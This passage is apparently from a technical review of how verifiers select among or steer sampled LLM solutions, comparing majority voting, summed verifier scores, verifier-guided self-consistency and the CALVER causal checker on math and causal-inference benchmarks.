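Their abstract gives "up to 8×" as the compute needed to match the vote, but the table shows that 8 is not an upper limit. The gains are also small in absolute terms. The MATH tests used 128 problems, so a 1.7% gain is about two problems, and a 2.5% gain on the 30 AIME problems is less than one.

Generative verification eventually overtakes majority voting because the vote's accuracy stops improving, which happened at around 128 solutions on MATH. The verifier helped most on the hardest MATH problems, where it raised accuracy over the vote's by up to 30% in relative terms. Better verifiers also need less compute, and a fine-tuned verifier reached the same accuracy as a prompted one with up to 16 times less.

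### Verifying only when the solutions disagree

If all N solutions give the same answer, the system can skip the verifier because there is nothing to select. Agrawal and colleagues did this with four solutions per problem. On GSM8K, verification added 43.6% to the number of tokens, and would have added 168% if they had also verified the unanimous answers.

The saving shrinks as problems get harder. The solvers were unanimous on 74.1% of GSM8K cases but only 10.1% of JEEBench cases, and 46.2% of those unanimous JEEBench answers (about 36 of 78) were wrong.

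Skipping verification when all the samples agree doesn't lower a selector's accuracy, since it could only have returned the same answer, but it does remove a possible warning that the answer is wrong. If the system can respond to a rejection by, for example, sampling again or passing the problem to a stronger model, it may be worth verifying unanimous answers on hard problems. On easy problems, most of that compute would go to confirming correct answers.

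### When no solution is correct

A sample may contain no correct answer, and unanimous wrong answers are one case of this. The counts below follow from Agrawal and colleagues' accuracy figures.

| Benchmark | Cases | Vote wrong | Correct answer in the sample | No correct answer in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1,170 | 135 | 71 | 64 |
| MATH-500 | 976 | 426 | 121 | 305 |
| JEEBench | 772 | 587 | 138 | 449 |

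On JEEBench, even a perfect selector would have left about three quarters of the vote's errors uncorrected, because none of the four solutions was correct in those cases. The four solutions gave the same wrong answer in only 36 of these 449 cases and disagreed in the rest.

A verifier can still be useful in those cases if it is allowed to reject every candidate. When gpt-oss-120b judged the solutions in free form, it picked no answer in 68.4% of the JEEBench cases where the solutions disagreed. A correct answer was present in only 6.1% of those cases, so for this verifier, picking no answer was strong evidence that the system needed new solutions.

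More sampling is enough if the correct answer is merely uncommon. An answer with probability 0.01 has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 299 solutions. If the solver almost never reaches the correct answer, the developer has to change what the solver writes by using another prompt, a stronger model, or guidance from the verifier during generation.

### Steering the solver while it writes

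Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency, the method proposed by Fadeeva and colleagues, applies the verifier to each step of a solution before the solver goes on to the next. The solver proposes a step, and two models score it. The first estimates V, the probability that the step is correct given the steps before it. The second estimates Q, the probability that a continuation from this point will reach the correct final answer. The system accepts the step with probability

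$$w=(VQ)^{\beta},$$

where β controls how much influence the verifier has. If it rejects the step, the solver proposes another, up to five in all. If it rejects all five, it picks one of them at random, with chances proportional to w/(1 − w). After building five solutions this way, it takes an ordinary majority vote.

Suppose one proposed step has V = 0.9 and Q = 0.7, and another has V = 0.3 and Q = 0.4. At β = 1, the system accepts the first with probability 0.63 and the second with probability 0.12. At β = 5, the probabilities fall to about 0.1 and 0.00002, so the system almost never accepts the second step, but it also often rejects good steps.

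Q is needed because a step can be correct without helping to solve the problem. In one transcript, a search guided by V alone kept calculating terms of a sequence, up to the 21st, with nearly every step scored 1.000, and never began the argument the problem required. To train the model for Q, Fadeeva and colleagues had the solver continue each partial solution ten times and used the share of continuations that reached the right answer as the target.

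The tests used two mathematics benchmarks and three others covering science, common sense and logic. The solver was Qwen2.5 Math 1.5B and the verifier had 7 billion parameters. Beam search, one of the alternatives, keeps only the highest-scoring partial solutions at each step.

| Method | MATH | OlympiadBench | Average of five benchmarks | Trillions of operations per MATH problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
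| Majority vote, 25 solutions | 76.5% | 38.7% | 56.2% | 45 |
| Summed score, 25 solutions | 80.5% | 43.6% | 59.4% | 253 |
| Best beam search, then a vote | 79.0% | 43.8% | 60.7% | 217 |
| Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency, β = 10 | 81.1% | 45.0% | 63.1% | 290 |

The lead over the summed score is 3.7 points, for about 15% more compute. Some of that lead depends on how the verifier's step scores are combined. When Fadeeva and colleagues scored each complete solution by its weakest step instead of multiplying all the step scores, the summed score rose to 61.1%. β = 10 was also the best of four values on these benchmarks, so 63.1% is probably a slight overestimate.

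Steering can still leave a wrong answer in the majority. If the acceptance rule worked perfectly at β = 1, each solution would appear in proportion to the solver's probability of writing it times the verifier's score. A vote among these solutions would favour the same answer as the summed score does in an unguided sample, so it would fail under the same condition. The measured averages were almost identical, at 59.5% for steering at β = 1 and 59.4% for the summed score. The improvement came from higher values of β, which give the verifier more weight. But at β = 10, the system rejected all five proposals on about two thirds of steps, so it mostly relied on the fallback, which only approximates the intended probabilities.

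The method brought missing correct answers into the sample. On 100 problems from each benchmark, coverage rose from 80% to 85% on MATH and from 46% to 52% on OlympiadBench at β = 5. In one geometry problem, every unguided solution was wrong. One assumed that four equal angles made up half a circle, and the verifier scored that step at 0.179. With guidance, the solver found the correct relation and the right answer, 14/5. But five guided solutions take about as many tokens as 25 ordinary ones, and more ordinary solutions would also have raised coverage.

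A bad verifier can do more damage when it steers the solver than when it only scores finished solutions, because steering can prevent the solver from writing correct solutions. If the verifier only scores, the correct solutions stay in the sample, and another rule can still choose them. In one example, the question was whether "pink" would appear on a dictionary page with the guide words "parrot" and "property". It would, since it falls between them alphabetically, and the plain vote got this right. But the verifier preferred solutions based on whether the words were related in meaning, and steering led the solver to the wrong answer.

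### Proofs and open text

Averaging by answer groups solutions that share an answer. All proofs of a theorem share the conclusion stated in the problem, so this grouping would put valid and invalid proofs together. Shi and Jin used a problem from the 2025 Canadian Mathematical Olympiad that requires proving that all the players on a hockey team end up voting for the same captain. Heimdall rejected one proof because its fourth step relied on a false assumption about how the votes move, even though the proof's conclusion was true.

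If each proof forms its own group, every group has M verdicts, so Pessimistic Verification subtracts the same penalty from each group's average. The rule then picks the proof with the highest average verdict, just as Best-of-N with repeated checks does, and a single persuasive but wrong proof can win.

For open text, one alternative to an ordinary vote is Universal Self-Consistency, a 2023 method that shows a model all the solutions and asks which is most consistent with the rest. Agrawal and colleagues tested it on mathematics, where an ordinary vote is also possible. Its accuracy differed from the vote's by +0.9, +0.4 and −1.9 points on their three benchmarks, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Because the method still relies on agreement, it is unlikely to fix a common mistake in open text either.

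### Questions with several valid answers

When a question has more than one correct answer, the correct solutions split their votes. *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* (Vaidya, Jerzak and colleagues, 2026) describes a solver that gives a valid answer 60% of the time, spread evenly over four answers, and the same invalid answer the other 40%. Each valid answer has a probability of only 15%, so the invalid one wins the vote even though most solutions are right. By the paper's bound, a vote over 200 solutions returns a valid answer less than 1% of the time.

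More generally, if valid answers have total probability ρ, spread evenly over k answers, and all the invalid solutions agree, the vote settles on the invalid answer whenever

$$k>\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}.$$

With ρ = 0.6 the right side is 1.5, so two valid answers are enough.

The summed score has the same weakness. For any one of the four valid answers to win, the verifier must accept it more than 0.40/0.15, or about 2.7, times as often as the invalid answer. The mean score doesn't depend on group size, so a valid answer needs only a higher acceptance rate than the invalid one. But splitting still leaves each valid answer with fewer verdicts, so Pessimistic Verification penalises it more.

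Vaidya and colleagues studied questions about cause and effect. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a drug speeds recovery. Age affects both recovery and which clinic people attend, and the clinic determines who gets the drug. The researcher can remove the resulting distortion by comparing people of the same age, people at the same clinic, or people who match on both. All three answers are valid, but an exact-match vote counts them separately.

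Their system, CALVER, has the solver set out each solution in six labelled parts, including the causal graph, the proposed variables and the final answer. A program checks each part using the mathematical rules for causal graphs, and the system returns the solution that passes the most checks. Checking each solution takes 1 to 8 milliseconds.

CALVER was tested on 126 questions with eight models and eight solutions per question. In 576 samples that contained a valid answer, an invalid answer was the sole winner of the vote 226 times, or 39%. CALVER picked a valid answer in 68.6% of those cases. Over all 576 samples, it replaced an invalid winner with a valid answer 197 times and did the reverse 54 times. In a wider comparison, it was right 42.1% of the time, while the vote, a reward model and a language-model judge were all near 30%. A larger judge with 72 billion parameters, given the same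 causal graph, matched the vote.

CALVER had an advantage in this test that most verifiers lack, because its program and the grading used the same definition of a valid answer. A harder test gave the solver a story instead of a graph, so CALVER had to check each solution against the graph the solver had drawn. Accuracy still rose from 33.3% to 50.9%. The method works only where a program can test validity, and Vaidya and colleagues had little success replacing the program with a learned model. A process reward model trained on the checker's scores selected answers no better than the vote did.

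When a model can extract the causal graph reliably, solving the problem directly works better than checking candidates. On problems where the text named every connection and the extracted graph was usable, an exact solver was right 92.8% of the time and CALVER 83.7%. When the connections were embedded in a story, the solver was right 83.7% of the time and CALVER 85.6%.
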